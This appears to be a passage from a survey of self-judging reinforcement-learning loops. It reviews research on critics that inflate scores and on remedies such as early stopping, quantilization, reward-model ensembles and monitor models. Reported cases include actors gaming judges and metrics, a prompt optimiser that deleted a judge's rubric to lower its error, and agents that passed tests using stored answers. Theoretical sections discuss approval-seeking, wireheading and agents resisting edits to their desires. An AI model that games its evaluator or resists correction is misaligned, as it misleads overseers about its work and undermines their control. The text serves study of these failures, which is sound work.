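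*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's scores for open-ended writing with human ratings. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both author and judge, revising each of 23 human-written college application essays five times under a shared list of criteria. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds each role could see, which gave four settings and 92 series of essays per model. Three annotators, from a group of 23 with a background in the humanities, rated each essay from 1 to 10, and none saw two versions from the same series.

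With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings and stayed high even as the human ratings fell in the last round. The judge's scores and human ratings agreed closely on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. Human ratings of the depth of ideas, detail and style levelled off after one revision or later declined. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but human ratings of its later drafts were rising.

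A second copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human annotators' scores, so using a language model as the judge does not by itself explain the inflation. The inflation appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was worse with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the annotators' was not statistically significant, although each setting had only 23 series. A judge without the history might make a better stopping rule, but its scores never influenced the revisions in this experiment, and an actor that revised until those scores were high enough could start to exploit this judge too.

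An example from Pan and colleagues shows how unstable such a rule can be. The author returned an essay unchanged, yet the judge lowered the essay's score for detail from 9 to 7 and asked for more. A rule that stopped at 9 would have ended the process one round earlier, based on a score the judge did not repeat.

More recent work finds similar problems with stopping rules in systems that revise code and prompts. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues of agents that repeatedly optimise code. In 73.8 per cent of optimisations on KernelBench, which concerns programs for graphics processors, the agent improved an easily computed measure without improving performance on the real task. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8 per cent. The feedback came from running the code, so even a rising score from execution can be a poor reason to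 accept a revision.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a commercial system in which language models rewrite the prompts used for reviewing contracts and code. When a judge rejects a change, the model that wrote it tries again, with the objections and its earlier failures included in its input. Wahi notes that the model can learn from this record to satisfy the judge instead of solving the task, so the system allows only three attempts before it abandons the change and restores the last version that worked. The limit reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If a judge accepts 30 per cent of bad changes, and the attempts are independent, it will accept at least one of three bad changes 66 per cent of the time.

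### When a satisfied critic ends training

A satisfied critic can stop the actor's learning even if nobody ends the run. The actor learns only from score differences among answers to the same question, so a question whose answers all get the same score has no effect. If the training includes a KL penalty, the only remaining push is back towards the reference model.

For a critic that only accepts or rejects, let p be the chance of acceptance and n the number of answers in a group. If the verdicts are independent, the share of groups with identical verdicts is

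pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

Before Zhou's training, p was 0.716, and the actor wrote four answers to each question. About 73 per cent of groups would then contain both an accepted and a rejected answer, which makes them usable for training. After training, p averaged 0.938, and that share would fall to about 23 per cent. Zhou used DPO instead of group averages, but the same count applies because each training pair needs one answer of each kind.

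A checker with the reference answers would still have found both right and wrong answers in about 59 per cent of the groups, because the actor's accuracy was only 20 per cent. The actor still had plenty to learn, but the critic's scores no longer differed enough between answers for it to learn from them. On a chart of the run, this would look like success, with a high, steady score and hardly any change in the weights.

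With graded scores, training continues even after the critic would accept every answer, because an answer given a 99 per cent chance of being right still scores higher than one given 98 per cent. This allowed the reward in Rentschler and Roberts's long training run to keep rising while accuracy collapsed. Subtracting the mean makes the updates smaller as the scores converge, but dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, cancels that effect. GRPO can therefore update the actor as strongly when the critic is nearly certain that every answer is right as when it is undecided. For example, four answers with scores of 0.980, 0.985, 0.990 and 0.995 get the same advantages as four with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, because the scores are evenly spaced in both groups.

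### Stopping while the score is still rising

If true performance peaks before the critic's score does, designers need to stop training earlier. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for stopping early in decision problems with a finite number of states and actions. It compares a true reward with an imperfect one, which corresponds to the critic's score.

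We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action in that state and adding the results gives the policy's total reward. Each policy is then a point in a space, and each reward function has a direction in which its total rises fastest. The angle between the directions of two reward functions measures how much they disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies in the same order.

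The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Training starts inside it and moves in the direction of the critic's reward, which also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards' directions is below 90 degrees. When training reaches a side of the region, it has to turn and move along that side, which still raises the critic's reward but may lower the true one.

Suppose designers know that the angle is at most θ. They should stop when

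(rise in critic's reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of critic's reward vector)

For example, if the length is 1 and θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is 0.5. A step at angle φ to the critic's direction raises the critic's reward by cos φ per unit of distance. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is a further 30 degrees from the step, so the true reward changes by cos(φ + 30°) per unit of distance.

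| Angle of the step, φ | Rise in critic's reward | Worst-case change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | +0.87 |
| 50° | 0.64 | +0.17 |
| 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 |

The rule allows the first two steps and stops before the third, although the critic's score would have kept rising. Waiting until the score stops rising is the same as setting θ to zero, which assumes the critic is perfect.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small grids, trees and randomly generated problems. Without it, the true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The rule prevented this every time, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule has to prevent a fall in every possible true reward within the angle θ, so it often stops training while the actual one is still rising.

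The rule also needs information that a closed loop lacks. If the designers set θ too low, the guarantee fails, and the loss can be as large as with no rule. If they set it too high, training is safe but stops sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from how the critic learned and how much data it had, or directly from expert judgements of the true reward, which are an external signal. The calculation would also be very hard for a language model, because its states include every possible beginning of an answer. Finally, the theorem assumes that the critic's reward stays the same, so it does not cover a live critic.

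Researchers often decide when to stop by testing the actor on questions with known answers. Rentschler and Roberts note that this can avoid the collapse but leaves the critic just as easy to exploit. It also requires labels, so it can't be used in fields without reliable answers. Where such answers exist, the number of labels needed can be modest. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent at two standard errors takes about 350 independent questions per checkpoint, and usually fewer if every checkpoint answers the same questions.

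### Settling for "good enough"

Another approach is to set a standard in advance and stop searching when an option meets it, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. This avoids choosing an answer because it has the highest score, which may reflect the critic's error more than the answer's quality. However, the rule doesn't determine which acceptable option the system will find. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses the objection that a satisficing system could even meet its standard by creating another system that maximises.

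The announcement presents a more precise proposal, the quantilizer, by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the institute. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the answers people would ordinarily give. It ranks the answers by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities.

Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely answers with scores spread evenly from 0.001 to 1. Every score is accurate except the top answer's, which leaves out a harm of 10.

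| Answers kept | Average score | Chance of the bad answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| Top 50% | 0.75 | 0.2% | 0.73 |
| Top 10% | 0.95 | 1% | 0.85 |
| Top 1% | 1.00 | 10% | about 0 |
| Highest only | 1.00 | 100% | −9.00 |

Moderate selection does best here, but the best fraction depends on the hidden cost, which the designers do not know.

A quantilizer limits the damage by making any answer at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. With q at 0.1, the expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. Best-of-10 sampling puts the same limit on each answer's probability. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out when quantilization gives the best possible guarantee. The critic may overrate answers by any amount, but there must be a limit on how far it underrates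 them, and the average hidden harm of ordinary answers must have a known upper bound. If the critic's errors have no limit in either direction, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

The limit helps against rare disasters but much less against common mistakes. Zhou's actor was wrong 79 per cent of the time before training. A limit of ten times that rate is above 100 per cent, so it would rule out nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. In a self-judging loop, the obvious candidate is the original actor, with all its existing mistakes.

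The limit weakens further if designers train the actor to imitate the selected answers and then select again from the new actor, because the factors multiply. With q at 0.1, six rounds could make an answer a million times as likely, so a one-in-a-million failure could become the usual result. Quantilized training therefore needs a fixed number of rounds or a base distribution that never changes.

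Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In Hopper, a one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward, though the real aim was to keep moving without falling. A standard learning algorithm leaned forward and fell. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1 per cent of recorded human attempts did much better than one that imitated them all. Quantilizers beat the algorithm that maximised the flawed reward in all three tasks, but in Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. *When to use quantilization*, an online essay using the same framework, explains that selection is worth the risk only if some fairly common actions are much better than average.

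Such restraint also gives up some of the benefit of a good critic. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that systems which optimise less strongly would lose a good deal of performance, because the restriction affects all their planning, not only the harmful part. It concludes that this safeguard is unlikely to be worth the lost performance.

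## Which checks keep the critic tied to the target?

Early stopping and weaker selection limit the harm a flawed critic can do, but they don't fix its flaws. Other remedies try to make the score harder to exploit, and they differ in how much outside information they use. Some only combine several critics or change the question the critic answers. Others add a second model that monitors training. A few use evidence from the environment or human labels, so the training signal no longer comes only from the actor's own critic.

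### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of separately trained reward models. Developers can use the average of their scores as the reward, or the lowest score if they want to be cautious. Baldo and colleagues cite two 2024 papers on ensembles, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, and *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues. The second paper's subtitle states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

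Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces only the errors that differ between them. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, choosing the best of 16 answers by one critic's score brought a real gain of 1.25. Suppose that half of the error variance is shared by all the reward models, perhaps because they learned from the same ratings, and the other half is specific to each. Averaging five models then cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.6 and raises the gain to 1.40. An unlimited number of models would raise it only to 1.44, compared with 1.77 if they shared no errors.

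Taking the lowest score helps more against rare, huge errors, but only if the models overrate different answers. The panels of language-model judges and the 20 offline critics described earlier shared too many mistakes for this to work well.

The combined critic is still the only reward, and running five models takes about five times as much computation per answer as running one. Baldo and colleagues doubt that any combination of reward models can stay free of exploits throughout training.

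### Asking the judge to look for errors

A judge's score also depends on what the judge is asked to do. Zhou's judge rejected far more wrong answers when it had to write its own answer first. Wahi found that rewriting a judge's rubric (its list of criteria) over six rounds soon stopped helping, and that only fixing the order of the judge's output gave a reliable gain.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu et al., 2026) compared four ways of questioning the same judge. The actor was a 12-billion-parameter image generator that edits a photo so that the person appears to wear a different garment. Fabric can hang in many acceptable ways, so there is no single right image. GPT-5-mini judged each result, and its score was the only reward during 60 training steps.

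GPT-5 measured the outcome by counting the errors in the trained actors' images, giving serious ones more weight. The table shows the average count (lower is better) separately for garments photographed flat and garments photographed on another person.

| Reward | What the judge does | Flat | On a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before this training | | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Explicit error count | Lists the errors, which a formula turns into a score | 6.03 | 5.72 |
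| Rubric | Writes criteria for the task, then passes or fails each one | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Direct score | Rates the overall quality | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Implicit error count | Counts errors internally and scores five aspects of the image | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Having the judge list errors failed because its lists were too inconsistent. In one group of eight images, the garment was a long-sleeved dress. The judge listed no errors for an image without the sleeves and gave it a perfect score, while an image with the right sleeves scored 0.874 because of two smaller faults. The error counts in this group ranged from 0 to 17.

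With the implicit count, the judge still wrote a short summary of the errors, but the reward no longer depended on the summary's wording. This method gave the best results, though they were only slightly better than the direct score's. For garments photographed on a person, most of that advantage came from rescaling the scores within each group; without this step, the error count was 5.26.

Training on the rubrics gave worse results than training on the direct score, and for garments photographed on a person, the results were slightly worse than with no training. One rubric had 37 criteria, but 19 of them were general checks, such as whether the image was blurred. All eight images in the group passed those 19 checks, so they could not help the actor learn which image was best.

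The rubric reward also peaked near step 40 and later fell to 0.16 below its starting value, while the implicit count's reward ended 0.018 above its start. The implicit count's reward is the same at step 60 and at the end of its log, which suggests that its run stopped there. At step 60, the rubric reward was still 0.044 above its start, so the contrast may partly reflect the rubric's longer run. By the separate error count, both actors did best around step 40 and had become worse by step 60. The better question, the implicit count, led to the better peak, with 4.80 errors against 5.06 for the rubric.

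The actors also exploited flaws in each reward. The actor trained on rubrics smoothed away fabric patterns, and the one trained on direct scores made colours more vivid. The actor trained on the implicit count sometimes changed the background to resemble the garment photo's background. The implicit count needs one call to the judge per image, while the rubric needs two. A judge from another model family ranked the methods in the same order, but people did not rate the trained actors' images.

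### Comparing answers on a growing list of criteria

A judge can also compare answers instead of scoring each one separately. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The actor wrote eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. A story's score on that criterion was the share of the other seven stories it beat.

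If every pair has one winner, the average score in a group is always one half. The judge therefore cannot give all the stories top marks and leave the actor with nothing to learn from. But the average also cannot show whether the stories are improving, so it doesn't help in deciding when to stop. Comparing stories in pairs doesn't remove bias either, because a judge that favours long stories can pick the longer one every time.

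To make such biases harder to exploit, Motwani and colleagues changed the target during training. The actor starts with one criterion and receives another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the earlier ones split the rest equally, so with four criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. They chose 100 steps because, when actors trained on a single criterion for 200 steps, performance on that criterion kept improving but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

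The table shows the effect of each change separately, measured as the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.2 preferred the trained actor's story to the untrained model's.

| | All criteria from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Comparison brought most of the improvement in writing. On HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, adding the criteria gradually mattered more. With separate scores, the result improved by 8.3 per cent when all the criteria were used from the start and by 13.4 per cent when they were added gradually. With comparisons and gradual criteria, it improved by 14.6 per cent. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score health criteria without a comparison because these criteria are more concrete, for instance whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects.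 They derived the criteria from the benchmark's own grading criteria, which gave the actor outside information about how its answers would be graded.

The gradual method also reduced repetition. With a fixed rubric and separate scores, the actor repeated phrases more often and sometimes inserted non-English words. Its entropy fell to 73 per cent of the initial value, compared with 93 per cent for the full method. Adding a KL penalty to the full method lowered the actor's win rate from 73.9 to 50.5 per cent, which made it hardly better than the untrained model.

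Three professional annotators preferred the full method's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. This is good evidence that training did more than raise the critic's scores. But the annotators did not compare the full method with an actor trained on a fixed rubric, so only the automated results show what the new method added. In those results, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained actor's stories in 59.2 per cent of pairs but scored them slightly lower on a rubric (40.0 compared with 40.8).

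The method needs at least 364 comparisons for each prompt, because eight stories form 28 pairs and the judge compares each pair on 13 criteria. The judge's preferences are still the only reward, though people have to supply the criteria.

### A second model that watches for bad habits

Baldo and colleagues developed Dynalize to stop their counselling and story-writing actors from repeating themselves. The original critic, a reward model, still scores every text, but two other language models find and penalise habits that it wrongly rewards.

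1. Every five training steps, GLM 5.2, a large language model, reads 32 recent texts. It sees their scores and whether each is above or below the average for its prompt.
2. GLM looks for faults in the higher-scoring texts. A fault must appear in texts for at least two prompts, and each round can add at most one penalty to the list.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new text against the current list.
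4. Each penalty that applies lowers the reward by 0.5. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled texts triggers it.

For example, a counselling reply that scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties drops to 0.4, so training favours a reply that scores 1.0 with no penalties.

The table shows the actors' benchmark scores at their best checkpoint and after all 200 steps. The counselling scale runs from 1 to 6, and the story scale from 0 to 100.

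| | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline, but did not eliminate it. GLM also scored both benchmarks, which could favour the method that used its penalties. The advantage was at least as large when two other models scored the counselling conversations, but no people rated the results.

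GLM found 20 bad habits in counselling and 15 in stories. Counselling replies contained several questions at once or restated the patient's words at length, and stories contained garbled fragments or kept raising the stakes to a cosmic scale. GLM's instructions had named stacked questions, excessive length and formulaic openings as typical faults, so it did not find all of these habits unaided.

Dynalize can only react to habits that have already appeared. Replies starting with "Okay" spread just as they did without it, until a penalty explicitly covered them. It also cannot catch a fault that GLM rates as good writing. GLM reads only 32 of the 2,560 texts produced in five steps, so the extra compute goes mainly to the smaller model, which has to check every text.

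The researchers also tried to correct the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the counselling run, each pairing a high-scoring reply that had no penalties with a reply that had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so training examples and trained a new reward model. A new actor exploited that model too, mostly through different habits. The usual accuracy test did not reveal this weakness, since the old reward model scored 78.48 per cent and the new one 78.61. The decline also occurred when the reward model could see several of the actor's replies in one conversation, which should have made repetition easier to notice.

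### A judge that inspects the result

A second model that reads only the same texts can't discover facts missing from them. This matters for agents that operate a computer, because a screenshot may not show whether a file contains the right data. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that can have the finished work inspected before giving a verdict.

The judge turns the task into a list of checks, then uses the agent's actions and latest screenshots to mark each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If it cannot reach a verdict, a separate model called the probe operates the program to look for the missing evidence. The judge can use the probe at most twice. If a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, one slide without notes proves failure, so a good judge uses the probe to look for such a slide instead of inspecting them all.

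Wang and colleagues started with examples written by another language model and kept only those whose verdicts matched the result of a program that checked the task. They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning, using the program's results as the external reward. Both the reward for a right verdict and the penalty for a wrong one were larger when the judge had not used the probe. They allowed only one inspection per finished task, because the probe's actions could change the state of the computer.

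The table shows how often each judge agreed with the checking programs. All three judges could use a probe. The trained judge had learned only from desktop tasks.

| Judge | Desktop | Mobile | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no judge training | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.4, no judge training | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained judge | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |

Without the probe, the trained judge's agreement on desktop tasks fell to 74.1 per cent, so the extra evidence helped. The judge also learned through training to specify where the probe should look. In one task it named the menu that contained the relevant setting, and the probe found the setting in two steps. When another judge left out the location, the probe failed to find the setting after nine steps. But the improvement on web tasks was small, and more than a third of the verdicts there were still wrong.

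Wang and colleagues then froze the judge and used its verdicts to train an agent. They gave the agent four attempts at each of 280 desktop tasks. The reported success rates correspond to 123 tasks solved at least once before training, 128 after training with the untrained judge, and 132 after training with the trained one. These differences are small and need replication. Without an agent trained directly on the checking programs' results for comparison, we also can't tell how much the judge's mistakes reduced the improvement.

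The judge used the probe in only 4.28 per cent of cases during the agent's training. Its verdicts disagreed with the true outcomes 18.6 per cent of the time. Successes marked as failures account for at most 4.6 of those percentage points, so most of the errors must have been failed tasks that the judge accepted or left undecided. An actor can learn to exploit errors in which the judge accepts a failed task.

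The judge's verdict is still the agent's only reward, but the loop is no longer closed because programs supplied the outcomes that trained the judge, and the probe can add new evidence about each attempt. Like Dreamer 4's reward predictor, the judge learned from real results before the developers froze it. The method therefore needs tasks with reliable checking programs and a working copy of the environment for every inspection. Training also reduced the number of tokens the inspections used. The trained judge's probe used 48 to 60 per cent fewer tokens than GPT-5.4's when GPT-5.4 also had worked examples in its prompt.

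### Giving labels and fixed rules the final decision

Wahi's prompt-rewriting system goes further by requiring more than the judge's approval to keep a change. A proposed change must first pass fixed mechanical checks, which the judge cannot override, and then be approved by the judge. The system then applies the change and keeps it only if the pass rate on labelled cases does not fall. Because the system leaves the model's weights unchanged, it offers only indirect evidence about training an actor.

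Wahi adopted this design after an early prototype improved its score by deleting the judge's instructions. The prototype's task was to bring a judge's ratings of code closer to human ratings on a five-point scale. One proposed change replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings in the required format, and the evaluation program filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the change.

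A constant rating can have a lower average error than a judge's ratings, even though it contains no information about quality. Suppose the human ratings for three programs are 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 4, 3 and 5. The errors are 2, 0 and 1, which average 1. Replacing the judge's ratings with 3s gives errors of 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. A mechanical check that rejects missing ratings would have stopped this change, whatever the average error.

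Labels and rules can fail too. In another case, agents passed every test by finding stored answers in their environment, although their true success rate was 68 per cent. Wahi now runs tests in isolated environments and includes some cases that no honest system could pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Wahi also keeps a separate set of cases out of the optimisation, and the system raises a warning if results improve on the training cases but not on these. These checks don't protect against a wrong label. When a data error reversed a label, the system deleted correct rules from its prompt to agree with it.

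The measurements also still depend partly on the judge. For tasks with free-form answers, a language model decides whether each answer meets a written requirement. In the code benchmark, people rated only 15 of the 54 collections of code, and a model adjusted to match their ratings rated the other 39. The test sets contain 9 to 100 cases, and repeating a test with nothing changed often moved the result by one case. In a set of 17, one case is about 6 percentage points, so the rule can keep a harmful change or reject a useful one by chance.

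Collecting labels is the main burden of this approach, and it is still uncertain how many a training loop needs. Rentschler and Roberts prevented most of the collapse with correct answers for only 1 per cent of their problems, but those problems had exact answers. In contract review, each label records a professional's decision, the passage it rests on and the reasons for it.

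## Does the actor come to aim at the critic's approval itself?

Better checks change which answers earn a high score, but they don't show how the actor arrives at those answers. It may have picked up habits that happen to score well, as when Baldo and colleagues' counselling actor came to open most of its replies with "Okay". Or it may use an internal representation of the critic to predict each possible answer's score, then choose the answer with the highest. An actor that does this is aiming at the critic's approval, whereas a habit can earn a high score without the actor predicting it.

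Suppose a judge gives higher scores to answers with many references, because well-researched answers usually have them. One actor has a habit of adding references, another predicts what the judge will reward, and a third tries to be accurate and consults sources for that reason. On ordinary training questions, all three write well-referenced answers and earn the same score, and they behave differently only in unusual situations.

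| Situation | Habit of adding references | Aims at approval | Aims at accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training question | Adds references | Adds references | Adds references |
| No reliable source exists | Adds weak or invented ones | Invents some if the judge won't notice | Admits there are none |
| A new judge is known to dislike references | Adds references | Leaves them out | Keeps the useful ones |

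Invented references would not show whether the actor has a bad habit or aims at the critic's approval. A better test is to change what the actor knows about its judge.

The difference matters because developers can find a habit and penalise it, as Dynalize does. An actor that aims at approval would take a new penalty into account when predicting its score. It might also behave well only when it expects a critic to see the result. The experiments on self-judging do not distinguish between a habit and aiming at approval. Zhou's actor learned to write more convincing wrong answers, but training could have gradually reinforced a neat layout without the actor ever predicting a verdict.

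### An actor that searches for highly rated plans

Since 2022, some alignment researchers have argued that designers should not build systems whose goal is a high rating. For example, an actor might propose plans for shortening a hospital's waiting times, and an evaluator might rate each plan by how far it expects waiting times to fall. If training fully succeeds in making a high rating the actor's goal, the actor has no separate reason to help patients. A plan that misleads the evaluator then serves the actor's goal as well as an effective plan with the same rating, and better than an effective plan with a lower rating.

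Selecting the highest-scoring output already favours outputs that the critic overrates, even when the actor isn't looking for the critic's errors. In this design, finding those errors also serves the actor's goal, so a more capable actor will be better at finding them. Meanwhile, the designers are working to fix the same errors that the actor is trying to find.

A better evaluator helps, but perhaps only for a while. Suppose one plan in a million is worthless but gets the evaluator's top rating, and no effective plan gets that rating. An actor that considers 1,000 random plans and picks the highest-rated one has about a 0.1 per cent chance of picking one of these worthless plans. If it considers 10 million, it will almost certainly pick one. To bring the chance back to 0.1 per cent, the designers would have to make such errors 10,000 times rarer. An actor that understands the evaluator could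 find such a plan after considering far fewer, by searching where mistakes are likely.

The argument holds even if the actor never interferes with the evaluator. The rating could be hypothetical, such as the one a particular expert would give the plan after studying it for a week. The actor would still benefit from finding a plan that the expert would overrate.

The danger doesn't apply to every use of evaluation. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an evening and picks the one that sounds most enjoyable is using a judgement to choose a good evening, not searching for the description that would produce the strongest feeling of enjoyment. The danger also shrinks when the actor has few options, because a choice among ten fixed moves leaves far less room to find an evaluator's mistakes than a written plan of several paragraphs does.

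### Why training on a score may not create that goal

Some of the researchers who gave this warning also argue that training on a reward does not generally produce a system that seeks the reward. They reason that the score affects a policy-gradient update only through the advantage, which sets the size and sign of the change in the weights. The actor need not receive the score as an input or represent it anywhere. If the actor solves an equation correctly and the critic scores the solution highly, the update strengthens the computations that produced the solution, which may have been about algebra. The update can strengthen a computation about the critic's reaction only if that computation contributed to the answer.

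Training that selects actors for high scores favours those that aim at high scores, but it equally favours those that aim at anything that always accompanies a high score. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a red door, no one can tell from its training record whether it has learned to seek rewards, doors or red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet most people do not organise their lives around having as many as possible.

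The mathematical guarantees that reinforcement learning finds the highest-reward policy do not settle this question either, because they typically assume that the agent tries every action in every situation repeatedly. A language model samples only a tiny share of possible answers and may never produce the highest-scoring one.

This argument is compatible with the warning about highly rated plans. The warning concerns an actor that already aims at approval, whereas a self-judging loop uses approval to change the actor's weights. Which goal those changes produce is an empirical question, and there are several reasons to expect approval to play some part in it.

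Language models are pretrained on text about judges, grading and reinforcement learning, so they may already compute what an evaluator will accept, and training on the critic's scores could reinforce those computations. Even a simple training algorithm can produce a network that does its own planning, and the network may plan for a high score. Training on varied tasks adds to the pressure to predict the critic, because doing so helps with tasks that otherwise require different skills, such as solving equations and writing stories.

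Mistakes by the critic can also give an advantage to an actor that aims at the critic's approval. Suppose the critic prefers the right answer on 90 questions out of 100 and a wrong answer on the other ten. An actor that is always right gives the preferred answer 90 times, while one that predicts the critic perfectly gives it 100 times. Training then favours the second actor, although it would equally favour habits that happened to fit those ten questions. If the critic made no errors, neither would have this advantage over always being right.

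When the actor is its own judge, the verdict is especially easy for it to predict, because its own weights can produce that verdict when given the judging prompt. The self-judging experiments did not test whether the actor uses this ability while it writes an answer.

### Would a direct goal be safer?

Those who warn against making approval the actor's goal propose that it aim instead at what the critic is meant to assess. The difference is like that between a restaurant cook who wants a clean kitchen and one who wants a good inspection report. Both scrub the worktops, but the second stops cleaning behind the fridge after learning that the inspector never looks there. If a stricter inspector checked there, the second cook would clean behind the fridge again but look for something else to skip.

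Opponents of the proposal reply that designers still have to train the direct goal into the actor, usually by evaluating its behaviour. If the hospital's evaluator counts patients who drop off the waiting list as treated, the actor may learn to aim for a short list. It would then pursue that goal as hard as an approval-seeking actor would pursue a high rating. Which design is better depends on whether a slightly wrong goal or an exploited evaluator is likely to cause larger errors.

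The critics also argue that an evaluator only has to be good enough that the actor cannot find its remaining errors. An evaluator that sees the actor's reasoning and training history, as well as the finished plan, is harder to mislead. It can give low ratings to plans that involve studying its weaknesses, or that would make the actor more capable without improving the evaluator. Tying the actor to an evaluator also has an advantage where people may not know exactly what they want, because the evaluator can favour plans that leave time to find out.

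Defenders of direct goals reply that their evaluator only has to be reliable during training. An approval-seeking actor keeps searching for as long as it operates, so its evaluator must be reliable for every plan the actor ever devises, including plans it devises after becoming more capable. They add that a somewhat wrong goal can still lead to acceptable results, whereas one badly overrated plan can be enough for disaster. Opponents accept that the evaluators are needed at different times, but point out that an actor with a direct goal must also keep that goal intact as it learns and changes.

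The two sides did not agree on which design is safer, but both expected evaluators to remain useful in training. The critics' defence is only partly reassuring for a closed loop, because a self-judge is no more capable than its actor. Without labels or other outside evidence, the designers also cannot tell whether the judge is reliable enough to resist exploitation.

### When the learned critic steers planning

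The argument that rewards merely reinforce past computations applies most naturally to an actor that responds directly to its input. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, considers an agent that plans. It learns a model of the world from experience and a value function from rewards, then chooses the plans that the value function rates highly. The critic's forecasts therefore determine what the agent does, as well as training the actor, so Byrnes treats them as the agent's desires.

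He pictures the learning rule as a demon that edits those desires. If the agent's value function gives an event 10 points but the reward is −5, the demon lowers the value of whatever the agent was considering at the time. The demon knows nothing about the world and follows simple rules, so it may credit the wrong thing. The agent and demon together work towards reward, while the planning agent pursues whatever its current desires favour.

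Byrnes notes that the agent can find and remove contradictions among its own forecasts without the demon. But only the demon, which has access to the rewards, can systematically direct the agent's desires towards particular things in the world. A loop without external reward lacks this correction, so the critic can become more consistent with itself while remaining wrong about the target.

Such an agent might come to desire the reward signal itself, which researchers call wireheading. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, in which the agent prefers more reward, all else being equal, from a strong one, in which it cares about nothing else. He expects the weak form to be more likely, partly because the learning process also gives credit to other things the agent has in mind when a reward arrives.

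The order of learning also matters. Suppose an agent has learned to predict correctly that eating sweets brings a reward of 1, and later discovers that an internal signal always accompanies this reward. The prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0, so there is no update and the signal gains no value of its own. The same reasoning suggests that an actor which already earns its scores through sound arithmetic would face little pressure to learn about the critic. The pressure would come from questions the critic gets wrong, where sound arithmetic fails to predict the score. This extension to self-judging is a conjecture, and many language-model actors have no value function of the kind Byrnes describes.

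Byrnes observes that purely learned rewards depend entirely on the learned model's accuracy, while rewards from the real world are rare and hard to obtain. He is interested in mixing the two. For example, when a person thinks of eating a salty cracker, a learned part of the brain predicts that the plan involves salt, while another part measures whether the body needs any. A judge that can inspect an agent's finished work combines learned and outside information in a roughly similar way.

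Byrnes also expects an agent that understands the demon to resist it by default, because changing its desires would keep it from achieving its present ones. In a later essay, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he criticises a plan for steering reinforcement-learning agents towards whatever their users want. He predicts that the resulting agents would cooperate only while it served their own interests. Both arguments are theoretical and concern powerful planning agents, which the small self-judging models in current experiments do not closely resemble.

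### Tampering with the score

Earlier theoretical work studied agents that could alter the reward they received. Everitt and Hutter (2018) list wireheading and delusion boxes among the sources of misalignment in reinforcement learning. The delusion box, introduced in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), sits between an agent and its environment and lets the agent choose what it observes. Ring and Orseau argued that an ideal reward-maximising agent would use the box to show itself the highest reward. They argued that agents that seek a goal defined by their observations, or that try to predict those observations correctly, would also use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge would not, because invented observations would teach it nothing about the environment.

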